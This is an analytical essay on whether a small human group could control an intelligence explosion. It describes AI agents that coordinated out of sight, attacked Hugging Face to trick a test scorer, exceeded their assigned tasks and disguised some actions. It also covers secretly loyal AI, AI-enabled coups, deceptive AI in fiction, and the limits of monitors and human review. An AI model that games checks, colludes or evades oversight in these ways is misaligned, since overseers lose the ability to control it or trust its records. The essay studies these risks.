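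But the team also takes Prometheus's advice on which politicians to support and whom to bribe. Engineers around the world build what its reports describe, including better hardware for Prometheus itself. It can affect the world through these people without a network connection. If its goals drifted, its advice might look just as good for a long time, and the Omegas have no independent way to check. Tegmark ends the story by asking what the team's plan was, but by then it is hard to tell how much of the plan came from Prometheus.

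Bostrom recognised this problem. He regarded confinement as a temporary measure at best. If a project can't align its AI, the AI holds the decisive advantage rather than the project. He also noted that people with a large lead may decline to use it. The United States tested an atomic bomb 49 months before the Soviet Union did, and it did not use that lead to take over the world.

The committee in *AI 2027* has a formal procedure and people who report problems to it, but its lead over competitors is only two months. A one-week investigation uses up more than a tenth of that lead, which gives members a reason to accept weak reassurances. They need somebody to notice Agent-4's deception early enough, even if they don't understand Agent-4 themselves, and they need to believe that person while the evidence is still ambiguous and competitors are close behind.

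### Small groups that took over large societies

All three scenarios are invented, and nobody has ever taken over the world. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) looks for partial precedents in the sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

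The conquerors used somewhat better weapons, long experience of war and a willingness to deceive to make much larger forces serve their own ends. Kokotajlo offered this as evidence against the view that nobody could take over the world without first having more power than everyone else combined.

One objection is that local people did most of the conquering. About 98 per cent of Cortés's army were local allies. The most important, the Tlaxcalans, had been fighting the Aztecs long before he arrived and had their own reasons to join him. Kokotajlo can fairly reply that recruiting other people's armies is how a small group wins. But then the lesson is only that a small group can do without overwhelming strength if enough people choose to help it, which they may not do.

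The other common objection is that disease explains the conquests. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed a large part of the population, and an epidemic had probably killed the previous Inca emperor, whose death led to a civil war shortly before Pizarro came. Kokotajlo answers that disease gave Albuquerque no such help in Asia. This is true, but Albuquerque's conquest was the most limited of the three. He took ports and sea routes, while the large states of India and the Middle East survived.

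Famous successes are also a biased sample, so judging an expedition's chances by Cortés alone would overstate them. About 300 men marched into Florida with Pánfilo de Narváez in 1528, and only four of them are known to have reached Mexico.

Even the successful conquerors did not stay in charge for long. The Spanish crown suspended Cortés as governor within a few years. Spaniards from a rival faction killed Pizarro in 1541. Albuquerque learned shortly before his death in 1515 that the king had given his post to one of his enemies. Each of them depended on a larger power for ships, reinforcements and legal authority, and that power could replace him. This matters more for premise 4 than the conquests themselves, because a group has to remain in control long after it has won.

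Kokotajlo warned that he was not a historian and that three cases could not prove anything about AI. He later read more history, and his overall opinion had not changed when he gave a talk published as *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. The cases show that a small group with modest advantages can sometimes win quickly. But such a group needs a great deal of help from other people, which advanced AI might make unnecessary.

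### From advanced AI to political power

Even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, leak plans or change sides. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power without the cooperation of soldiers and officials, including in established democracies. Their report for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, concerns systems that surpass the best human experts in the fields that matter most for seizing power, such as strategy and weapons development.

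The most direct route is to replace military and government staff with AI systems loyal only to a leader. The leader would then no longer have to persuade anyone, whereas Cortés had to offer the Tlaxcalans something they wanted.

The people who build an AI system might also make it secretly loyal to them while it appears to serve its official owner, and it might still pass security tests. This is a danger to a small group as well as to everyone outside it, because a committee might believe it was steering a project whose systems actually answered to one of the engineers.

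The third danger is exclusive access, where senior people at an AI company or in a government might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to gain power until nobody could oppose them. The Omegas do this in Tegmark's story and hardly need force, because they win over voters and buy out competitors.

Forethought considers leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to stage such a coup. They matter because of their positions, so a brilliant outsider would first need to get one. Its report supports the idea that a few people could take control, but gives no reason to expect them to be exceptional.

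A group that took control of a country would also not necessarily be able to steer an intelligence explosion, because its government could seize the country's largest data centres and still have a foreign rival a few months behind. All of these routes assume that the AI does what the group wants. An AI with its own goals could use the same routes against the people who thought it was loyal to them.

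### Who does the research in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic published figures in September 2026 on how much of their research AI systems do. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people still choose what the company researches and which findings to follow up, and they have the final say on whether a system is scaled up, paused or released. The company's researchers hand much of the rest to AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. Very little of the text these agents produce is high-level planning.

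That share is weak evidence of who is in control. A decision to abandon a project can fit in one sentence, while the project's code may run to thousands of lines, so an agent that influenced many decisions might still produce very little planning text. The frequency of human intervention is better evidence. People stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so the agents still needed direction on work of that length.

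By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of its human researchers. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, points out that this figure measures running time and doesn't mean the agents do the work of three extra researchers. An agent may spend hours on an approach that a person would drop in minutes.

Anthropic says that its AI, Claude, "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that this is AL4 on the company's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL3, Claude collaborates under close human direction. AL3 and AL4 together account for more than 90 per cent of the work, and Anthropic puts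 none of the work it measured at AL5.

Under the distinction between driving and steering, Claude does a growing share of the driving. A person still writes the instruction, but the scale doesn't measure whether that person could have spotted a subtle fault in the result.

The share of work led by Claude has grown very fast. Mint puts it at less than 1 per cent in February, while The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts it at 1 per cent in March. The difference hardly affects the trend. It matters more that Anthropic assembled the index from its own records, such as internal messages, and outsiders can't check how it classified them. A task may also count as "led" by AI whether it is trivial or decisive.

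Earlier company evidence was even weaker. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a February risk report in which Anthropic relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR concluded that the survey revealed little about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people answer such surveys inaccurately. The new index avoids some of these faults by using work records. METR also objected that research could speed up greatly before AI fully automated it. People could therefore lose control of the work while the index still showed nothing at AL5.

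Self-reported figures don't show whether AI research has begun to speed itself up. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. In their baseline model, better algorithms make further improvements harder or easier to find, and they also make AI more capable, which helps with the research.

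Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms directly changes the pace of further improvement by *a* per cent. It also raises AI capability by *c* per cent, and each 1 per cent gain in capability raises the pace by *b* per cent. Acceleration is self-sustaining if *a* + *bc* is greater than 1. With *a* = 0.4, *b* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.5, the total is 0.8, and growth gradually slows unless somebody adds people or chips. If AI became more useful to researchers and *b* rose to 1.4, the total would be 1.1 and growth would speed up by itself.

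Cunningham and colleagues don't have good measurements of each part of the loop, so they make a rough calculation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that the real figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, that makes research 2.4 times as productive, compared with the four times required. They therefore think the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining but that the loop is getting stronger, and they consider their estimate very uncertain.

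This gives the people in charge more control than they would have above the threshold. At present, a company could slow its progress by not buying more chips. If the loop sustained itself, the company would also have to take chips away from research or limit what its systems did with them. Such limits have to be broad, because computing power can shift to models they don't cover. When OpenAI restricted work with its Astra model in August, the computing power it gave to that class of model fell by 59 per cent in a week, but increases for other models offset about 85 per cent of the drop.

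### Whether the people in charge know what their systems do

An incident in July 2026 tested whether OpenAI knew what its agents were doing. The company had launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking skills and intended each to work alone. Some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

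These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They concluded that the attack was mainly meant to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that agents with impossible tasks could trick it into passing them. The agents' written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned work and joined in anyway.

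The agents organised themselves in a way that no person had designed. One became a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all assignments between agents. Others passed on parts of their assignments. Some took risks with their own tasks to get information for the rest, and together the agents achieved things that none could have alone.

The agents set up their main message board on 8 July and began the attack on the 11th. Activity fell on the 12th, when many of their runs ended for reasons METR doesn't know. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems. The company could stop its systems once it knew of the problem, but it found out too late to prevent the attack.

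Working out afterwards what had happened was also hard. The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They spent around $400,000 worth of computing credits and left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Their data was missing a small part of the relevant activity. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they checked, an agent had successfully disguised some of its actions, though only on a small scale.

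The investigators were able to work out the general course of events largely because the agents had written down their reasoning in a readable form. One investigator wrote in a post in The Code that the team also had no strong reason to think the AI they used for the analysis would sabotage it. The same investigator predicts that overseeing AI will get harder. A future inquiry might have to rely on systems as capable as the ones under suspicion, or even on copies of them.

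A test in which agents ran without close supervision may not generalise, because OpenAI's leaders may know much more about the projects they care about most. But a small group steering an explosion would also depend on thousands of agents for its tests and less important work, and trouble could start where nobody senior was looking.

A thorough inquiry also takes time. The Decoder reports that METR thinks an inquiry should establish whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause, which could take weeks or months. In *AI 2027*, the committee would lose its entire lead if an inquiry took two months.

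Anthropic's figures give an idea of how much of its AI agents' work people see in normal operation. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic monitor screened each action before it was taken and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000 in the month. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of these reach a person.

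Whether 50 is enough depends on how well the automatic review chooses them. If 100 of the flagged transcripts each week showed serious misconduct and the review ranked transcripts perfectly, all 50 that people read would be serious, and they would quickly realise there was a larger problem. If the review chose at random, they would see one serious case every 20 weeks on average. People can't tell how good the ranking is from those 50 alone, so they would also have to read some of the transcripts it passed over.

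### When approval stops meaning anything

A small group directing AI could have a great deal of work to approve. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a possible future in which people keep control of the direction while a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Each person would then be responsible for as much work as 100 to 1,000 people do now. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

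The time people spend on review limits how much AI can speed up a project. This limit follows from Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. Suppose people's review takes a tenth of a project's time, and AI does the rest 100 times as fast. The project then takes 0.1 + 0.9/100, or 0.109, of its original time, so it finishes about nine times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI could make it only ten times as fast. To make the project 50 times as fast, the reviewers would have to spend at most a fifth as long on it as before, however good the AI was.

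A group under pressure will be tempted to save that time by checking less. The change won't be visible at first, because the same people will attend the same meetings and still reject some proposals. An outsider who only counts rejections can't tell whether the group is still exercising judgement. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposals are harmful. Careful reviewers might reject 90 proposals, including 45 of the harmful ones, and let the other five through. Reviewers who understood nothing and rejected 90 at random would let about 45 harmful proposals through.

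People no longer steer the work in practice when they approve proposals without being able to tell good ones from bad ones and have no independent way to find out. A group could measure how close it is to this point by having someone slip proposals with known faults in among the real ones. If the reviewers caught nine in ten, their approval would be evidence that a proposal was sound, but if they did no better than chance, they would control the work in name only, even if every system still stopped on command.

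People have always approved things they don't understand. A president can choose an energy policy without knowing how to design a reactor, and a patient can choose a vaccine without knowing immunology. They rely on results, on experts with different interests, and on having time to change course. A small group could do the same with AI as long as these checks worked. It might use an AI from another developer to look for faults in a design, or try the design on a small scale first.

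These checks become less reliable in an explosion. The results of a bad decision may appear only after several more generations of AI have built on it. Advisers trained on the same data may share the same flaws, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. And the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked hard to find ways to alter the records of their own work, because they thought the scorer would read them. A group that judges its systems by their records has to keep those records where the systems can't reach them.

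The surest way to keep steering would be to let research go no faster than people can review it. That would give up much of the speed that the AI made possible, and the group would lose its lead if rivals didn't do the same. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes a letter in which employees of leading AI companies warn that progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control AI, while every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A group could work at its reviewers' speed while it had a large lead. Otherwise, it would have to choose between approving work it hadn't understood and letting somebody else steer.

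## Whether greater intelligence makes people act better

A small group might keep control of an intelligence explosion and still make terrible choices. Premise 5 is that the group would act well, which takes both good judgement and good values. It isn't obvious that exceptionally intelligent people are more likely than others to have both, and power can corrupt those who do.

### Shared human motives

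Yudkowsky and Soares would trust modestly enhanced people more than AI because such people would still be human. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they call humans "pre-aligned" because the smartest people alive have the same basic concern for others as everyone else. Enhancement would leave people's emotions and the general layout of their brains largely unchanged. Enhanced people would only need to become intelligent enough to work out how to build a safe superintelligence, and would not have to stay sane while their minds grew millions of times larger.

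They also hope enhanced researchers would catch their own errors without waiting for experiments to expose them. Their example is Einstein, who worked out general relativity from little evidence, long before anyone could compare clocks on satellites with clocks on the ground.

They make this conditional on the recruits being visibly altruistic from the start, gaining intelligence slowly, and working in an institution with well-designed incentives. These conditions are hard to meet with the methods most likely to produce large gains. An embryo can't show that it is altruistic, so a programme that starts with embryos could judge its members' characters only after they had grown up with their new abilities. Editing adults' genes would let a project choose volunteers with a record of decent behaviour, but nobody has shown that such editing raises intelligence.

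The argument from shared motives is strongest when the group is compared with an AI that doesn't care about people at all, because almost no human wants everyone to die. But ordinary motives also include ambition, resentment and favouritism towards one's own family, and the people who ordered the worst crimes in history had human brains and emotions too. Shared motives make a few terrible outcomes less likely, but they don't show that the group would act well.

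### How people compare with AI systems

Millidge starts from the same human motives but reaches the opposite conclusion. People have strong selfish drives, and intelligent sociopaths can hide their intentions for years. He argues that enhanced people would be harder to align than AI because nobody could inspect or correct them as much.

| Task | With an AI system | With a person |
|---|---|---|
| Reading its thoughts | Developers can read its written reasoning and examine its internal activity, possibly without its knowledge | Brain scans give crude information, and the person notices the scanner |
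| Controlling what it learns | Developers choose the training data | Parents and schools compete with everything else the person sees |
| Undoing a mistake | Developers can go back to a saved version | Nobody can restore an earlier state of a brain |
| Changing a trait | Developers can retrain the system or edit it directly | The person can resist persuasion, or pretend to accept it |
| Repeating a success | Every copy is identical | Even clones would differ |

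Millidge asks what society would do if a tenth of a generation of enhanced people turned out to be highly capable sociopaths planning to take over. A company can delete or retrain a dangerous AI, but doing the same to people would be monstrous. Learning from the mistake would also be slow, because each attempt to breed better characters would take about 20 years to assess. Neuroscience might eventually allow closer inspection of brains, but he thinks scientists who understood brains that well could probably emulate them or build AI on the same principles, which would leave little need for enhanced people.

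Millidge is right that developers have far more control over an AI system than anyone has over a person. But that control is useful only if they know what to look for and look in time. OpenAI's agents recorded their reasoning in readable form before and during the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, and the company still discovered the attack too late to stop it. People are also more familiar than AI systems. Everyone has a lifetime's experience of how humans behave, and laws and customs have developed around human faults, while each new AI model is partly unfamiliar even to its makers.

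His point about copying implies that a human team is more likely than a set of AI copies to include a dangerous member, but also more likely to include someone who would expose that member. Suppose that one enhanced person in 100 is dangerously antisocial. A team of 50 would then have about a 39 per cent chance of including at least one such person (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Screening that caught four out of five of them would reduce this to about 10 per cent. If a developer instead runs 50 copies of one AI model that has the same one in 100 chance of being dangerous, there is only a 1 per cent chance that any copy is dangerous, but if one is, all 50 are and none will report the others.

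Millidge also denies that people have special access to human values. He thinks the values most people want AI to have, such as fairness and selflessness, come mainly from culture and language, and he notes that language models already understand them well. But understanding a moral rule is different from following it. Swindlers can know that fraud is wrong and still commit it, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were going beyond their assigned work. If moral knowledge isn't enough to make an AI trustworthy, it isn't enough to make a brilliant person trustworthy either, so Millidge, Yudkowsky and Soares all need evidence about how intelligent people behave.

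### Intelligence and rational thinking

The hope that enhanced people would catch their own errors depends on intelligence being linked to rationality, which includes weighing evidence fairly and choosing actions that suit one's goals. The psychologist Keith Stanovich has argued for decades that intelligence tests miss much of rationality. His clearest evidence concerns myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence more favourably when it supports one's existing opinions.

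In one experiment, Stanovich and Richard West told Americans about a German car that was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About 78 per cent thought the United States should ban it. Another group read that the car was a Ford Explorer and that Germany was considering a ban, and only 51 per cent supported the ban. The difference was as large among the more intelligent participants as among the others. In other work, the two psychologists found a bias of this kind on 15 matters of opinion, and it was no smaller among the more able students on any of them.

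Intelligence does help when an experimenter tells people to set their opinions aside. For example, more intelligent people are better at ignoring the falsity of premises when asked whether a conclusion follows from them. Stanovich and his colleagues infer that intelligence helps people override a bias once they know they should, but does little to help them realise that they should. This matters for alignment research, where the dangerous errors are the ones nobody has warned the researchers about. An institution could supply some of the warnings, for example by paying some of its members to attack the others' conclusions.

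Myside bias is an unusually favourable case for Stanovich. *What intelligence tests miss*, from the British Psychological Society, reports that intelligence correlates at 0.20 to 0.35 with many tests of scientific and probabilistic reasoning. The correlation looks stronger when psychologists combine many such tasks. Stanovich and his colleagues built a long test of rational thinking, and Ritchie (2017) pointed out that scores on it correlated at 0.695 with a short set of verbal ability tests, which means the ability tests accounted for nearly half of the variance in the rationality scores. In a separate sample of 331 people, underlying measures of rationality and intelligence correlated at 0.54. *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots* (Dolan, 2025) reports research that goes further, raising the possibility that irrationality may be just another sign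 of lower intelligence.

These results conflict less than they seem to. A long rationality test contains many problems with a correct answer, and people taking it can tell that they should think carefully. Intelligent people do well in those conditions, but everyday arguments about one's own beliefs don't provide the same cue.

It seems more worrying that people of higher ability may have a larger bias blind spot, which is the tendency to think oneself less biased than others. West and colleagues found this pattern in 2012, but a later study did not. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, then tested 1,057 people in two experiments, using reasoning problems instead of the self-reported exam scores earlier researchers had used. The correlation between ability and the blind spot was 0.20 in both experiments, which accounts for only 4 per cent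 of the variance.

Even this small effect may not mean much. In the first experiment, the more able participants rated themselves as less biased, while in the second they rated other people as more biased. Participants had just read that people in general show each bias, so they could reasonably conclude that the average person was biased without concluding anything about themselves. The second experiment also found that more able people were less prone to three of the six biases tested. The discussion post *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases* notes that the original paper described most biases as weaker in people of higher ability, which a popular magazine account left out.

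Evidence is mixed on whether people who are good with numbers are more prone to motivated reasoning. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan and colleagues (2017) gave 1,111 Americans a table of results that was easy to misread. When the table was about a skin cream, numerate people interpreted it better. When the same numbers were about gun control, they used their skill mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so political disagreement was greatest among the most numerate. But a preregistered replication by Persson and colleagues did not find that numerate people were more biased than others, and neither did a later study by Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand that used a large American sample.

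Overall, this research suggests that intelligence mostly makes people somewhat more rational, but helps least when they are defending their own beliefs. Alignment researchers who have spent years on a theory would be in that position.

### Cooperation and antisocial traits

Good judgement can serve bad ends, so it also matters how intelligent people treat others. Economists study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019) uses the game to compare groups of students with higher and lower scores on a puzzle test. The students were not told how the groups had been chosen. The working paper of the same name reports on 792 students across several games.

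In each round, players earned 48 points each if both cooperated and 25 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the other got 12. Each round had a 75 per cent chance of being followed by another with the same partner, so a match lasted four rounds on average. Two players who always cooperated could expect 4 × 48 = 192 points each. Someone who defected from the first round, against a partner who cooperated in that round and then defected for the rest of the match, could expect 50 + 3 × 25 = 125. Defecting therefore gained 2 points in the first round but lost an expected 69 over the rest of the match.

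The two groups cooperated about equally often at first. Over the session, cooperation rose to between 80 and 90 per cent in the high-scoring groups and stayed at about 40 per cent in the low-scoring ones. High and low scorers gave similar answers when the economists asked about their moral reasons for cooperating. The difference arose largely because lower-scoring players more often lapsed and defected just after both players had cooperated. In games with no short-term temptation to defect, the two groups did about equally well.

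Intelligence seems to have helped the students pursue their long-term interests without making them kinder. When the chance of another round fell to 50 per cent, high-scoring groups also mostly failed to cooperate, even though cooperation could still have been profitable. In mixed groups, however, the higher-scoring players did not profit at the others' expense, and everyone's earnings tended to converge.

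That happened when nobody knew their partner's score. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* found that cooperation fell when players could see each other's scores, because more intelligent players were less trusting of less intelligent partners. In one version of another game, where players prefer different outcomes but both lose if they fail to coordinate, the more intelligent players tried to force their preferred outcome. Enhanced people would know they were enhanced, and so would everyone they dealt with. They might cooperate very well with one another but badly with the rest of humanity, which would make them effective as a group without making them benevolent.

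Antisocial personality traits have almost no relation to intelligence in the range that psychologists can study. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle et al., 2013) combined 48 samples and found no consistent link between general mental ability and narcissism, Machiavellianism or psychopathy. Later work on psychopathy alone found a correlation of about −0.07. Convicted criminals have lower average intelligence scores than other people, but clever criminals may be harder to catch. These findings contradict the cliché of the evil genius, but they also give no reason to expect a genius to be unusually good. A genius with only ordinary malice could still do far more harm than most malicious people.

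### Why the studies stop far short of seven standard deviations

TsviBT's target for enhancement is an IQ of 205, seven standard deviations above the mean, and none of these studies included anyone close to it. A random sample of 1,057 people would typically include one or two with IQs above 145, which is three standard deviations above the mean, and would have about a one in 740 million chance of including anyone above 205. The tests were also too short to tell very high scorers apart. Mandel and colleagues used eight reasoning problems in one experiment and ten in the other, so a bright person and a genius could both have solved them all.

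If researchers extended the trend in a straight line, the result would depend heavily on which correlation they used. With Ritchie's figure of 0.695, people seven standard deviations above average in intelligence would be 4.9 above average in rationality. With a correlation of 0.20, they would be 1.4 above. Myside bias has a correlation near zero, so they would be about as prone to it as anyone else. The weak correlation with psychopathy would put them about half a standard deviation below average on that trait, so many of them would still be more psychopathic than the average person.

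There is also no good reason to expect the relationship between intelligence and good behavior to be linear. The correlations describe differences between existing people, who also differ in upbringing, health and education, and they don't show what would happen if someone raised intelligence on its own. Very strong genetic selection for intelligence might also change personality. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that reliable self-correction might appear only above the intelligence of any living person, which studies of university students can't test. The most intelligent people in history are closer to the relevant range, but there are very few of them.

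### Von Neumann and preventive war

John von Neumann is the usual example of extreme intelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares use him as a benchmark for it. He made major contributions to mathematics, quantum theory, economics and computing, and helped design the plutonium bomb. He was also one of the few prominent scientists to favour a preventive nuclear war against the Soviet Union. Just after his death in 1957, *Life* magazine quoted him as asking in 1950 why people who were willing to bomb the Soviets tomorrow should not do it today.

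He reportedly thought war was inevitable, and his conclusion follows fairly easily from that belief. Suppose an early attack would kill 10 million people, and a later war between two heavily armed countries would kill 100 million. If deaths were all that counted, attacking early would be better whenever the chance of the later war was above 10 per cent. Someone who considered that war nearly certain would see an overwhelming case for attacking. But if the true chance was 5 per cent, the attack would kill 10 million people to prevent an expected 5 million deaths.

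The two countries never fought a nuclear war, so his forecast seems to have been wrong, and acting on it would have been catastrophic. Mathematical ability doesn't prevent this kind of mistake. He could reason perfectly from the premise that war was inevitable, but that premise was a political judgement on which he had no special authority. The calculation also equates killing millions of people now with failing to prevent uncertain deaths later, which many people would reject whatever the numbers were. A group directing an intelligence explosion might face a very similar choice if it believed that a rival was about to build a dangerous superintelligence.

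Von Neumann's case alone can't show that intelligence makes people reckless. He lived through a short-lived communist government as a teenager in Hungary, and his lasting hatred of communism may explain more than his intellect does. The remark comes from a magazine, and it is hard to know how seriously he meant it. Less brilliant people held the same view, including the US navy secretary Francis Matthews, who in 1950 publicly suggested starting a war for the sake of peace. The peaceful outcome might also have been lucky. Still, the case refutes the idea that someone this intelligent reliably reaches safe conclusions about war. Brilliance did not bring physicists to a common view either, since Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard campaigned for international control of nuclear weapons.

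### What enhanced people would work on

Even decent, sensible enhanced people could make matters worse by speeding up dangerous AI research. TsviBT examines this possibility in two essays, which assume that enhancement would be widely available because restricting it would be impractical and unfair.

TsviBT's *HIA and X-risk part 1* gives the hopeful case for human intelligence amplification (HIA). It begins with a "reversal test". Few people think humanity would be safer if everyone were less intelligent, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the safest, so more intelligence would probably help. TsviBT also argues that good outcomes need more understanding than bad ones. For example, anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but only a surgeon knows where to cut and what to do next. Similarly, someone who only wants to build a powerful AI can learn from many failures,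 while someone who wants the first superintelligence to be safe may have just one attempt and must work out more of it in advance.

Intelligent people might also be quicker to see the danger of superintelligence. TsviBT compares them to people who saw the first figures from a pandemic and understood what exponential growth would mean. If many people who were obviously cleverer than today's AI researchers warned against building it, those researchers would find it harder to dismiss the warnings as ignorance. If millions of geniuses were curing diseases, there would be less reason to risk building AI in the hope that it would do the same.

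In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, TsviBT collects the opposing reasons but warns that many are deliberate attempts at self-doubt, not settled beliefs. The essay distinguishes "Red" research, which scales up proven methods with huge amounts of money and computing power, from "Blue" research, which looks for new ideas. Enhanced people would speed up Blue research most directly because it depends on difficult ideas. Blue research is also harder to regulate because it needs no large data centre. Many enhanced people might enjoy such work, which is technical, ambitious and possible to do alone, and the companies doing Red research could offer them large salaries.

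Exceptional people may help safety research less than they help AI research. AI researchers can try many things in parallel and immediately see which ones work. Alignment researchers have to understand a growing list of reasons simple solutions fail, and they can't yet test their ideas on the systems that worry them most. They may also need patience, humility and suspicion of their own work, which don't reliably increase with IQ.

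Amdahl's law shows how much this difference matters. In this example, enhanced people speed up only the hard thinking, and everything else takes as long as before. The table uses invented figures for three projects that would take 10, 15 and 20 years without enhanced people.

| Project | Share of time spent on hard thinking | Years without enhancement | Years with enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI by Red research | 50% | 10 | 6.7 |
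| Dangerous AI by Blue research | 90% | 20 | 8 |
| Alignment, thinking 3 times as fast | 90% | 15 | 6 |
| Alignment, thinking only 1.5 times as fast | 90% | 15 | 10.5 |

Both kinds of AI research get the full threefold speedup. If alignment gets it too, it finishes slightly early instead of five years late. If alignment gets only half as much benefit, it still finishes nearly four years late, and everybody has less time to prepare. The calculation also leaves out how many people choose each kind of work, which could matter more than how fast they think.

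People's choices so far are not encouraging. Several founders of OpenAI and Anthropic were unusually worried about the dangers of AI, and they responded by building it, partly because they thought others would do so less carefully. Someone who recognises a danger still has to decide what to do about it, and a confident person may decide that she is the one who can handle it. TsviBT lists this overconfidence among the risks. The first enhanced people might also form a close community, share the same mistakes and check one another less than a more varied group would.

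Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about AI risk for many years, raised a more basic objection in the discussion below the second essay. He estimated that about 11 million people have IQs above 145 and observed that almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI, even now that the subject is familiar. He inferred that intelligence has surprisingly little to do with strategic competence, the ability to see which problems matter most and act on them. On his view, enhancement would do little to fix humanity's main weakness and might create harder problems.

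Another commenter pointed out that the estimate of 11 million applies the average IQ of rich, healthy countries to the whole world. Dai had AI models redo the calculation. With a global average of 90 instead of 100, the total fell to 1 million. Using regional averages gave 7.5 million, including 6.1 million in East Asia. Further corrections for China reduced the East Asian figure to between 4.5 and 5.5 million, for a total of roughly 6 to 7 million. The revision doesn't weaken his argument, since even 1 million people would be far more than the number who work on AI safety.

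His inference is weaker than his observation, though. Suppose that 1,000 people work on AI safety and that 200 of them are among 6 million people with IQs above 145. Then about one in 30,000 very intelligent people would work on it, compared with about one in 10 million other people. Intelligence would be strongly related to working on AI safety even though almost no very intelligent people did so. Part of that relation would come from the job's technical demands, and some very intelligent people who don't work on it have presumably considered the risk and think it exaggerated.

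The low absolute rate matters most if enhancement is open to everyone. At one in 30,000, a million enhanced children would produce about 33 safety researchers. A small project could instead recruit adults who already cared about the problem, or raise children to care about it, though the children might come to disagree. The group's good intentions would then come from selection or upbringing rather than from its intelligence.

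### Whether decent people's values would still agree

A group of rational, cooperative and sincerely altruistic people might still create a future that people outside the group hated. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Carlsmith asks what would happen if one decent person's values shaped the entire future. Yudkowsky has argued that an AI with almost the right values could produce a worthless future if it pursued them to the extreme. For example, an AI that valued happiness but had no concept of boredom might repeat one perfect experience forever. Carlsmith points out that this argument, as usually stated, does not depend on the mind being artificial. If small differences in values are disastrous when those values are pursued to the extreme, differences between people's values might be too.

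Suppose that Ana values pleasure, while Ben values pleasure multiplied by variety. In ordinary life, richer and freer societies have more of both, so Ana and Ben support the same policies and consider each other good people. Now suppose that a superintelligence can divide 100 units of resources between pleasure and variety in any way. Ana would put everything into pleasure, which would give her a score of 100 and Ben a score of 100 × 0 = 0. Ben would divide the resources equally, which would give him a score of 50 × 50 = 2,500 and Ana a score of 50, half of her maximum. They agreed before because nobody could offer them pleasure without variety.

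Imperfect agreement isn't enough to cause this. If two people's opinions of all possible futures were normally distributed and correlated at 0.9, the first person's favourite out of 1,000 futures would on average be 3.2 standard deviations above her mean and 2.9 above the other person's, so both would rate it very highly. The problem arises only if the correlation breaks down among futures unlike anything people have experienced. Carlsmith quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to railway lines that share a route through several stations and then separate towards opposite ends of the map. Most moral systems condemn stealing from the poor, but followers who took them to extremes would want completely different worlds.

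People already have disagreements of this kind. Some of Carlsmith's friends see nothing wrong with endlessly repeating the best experience, or with living in bliss inside a simulation. Yudkowsky considers both terrible losses. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while some negative utilitarians care only about preventing suffering and might prefer an empty universe. Many people's values are also partly selfish. Two complete egoists with identical characters can want incompatible things, because each wants the best for himself.

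Carlsmith says nobody has yet properly defended the convenient hypothesis that people would come to agree after enough careful reflection. If moral questions have correct answers, as physical ones do, more intelligent people should be better at finding them, and enhancement would bring their values closer together. If moral questions don't have such answers, reflection might take two people further apart, and cleverer people would follow their different principles to stranger conclusions. Millidge says that values have changed so much over the centuries that many past societies would regard the present one as a moral failure.

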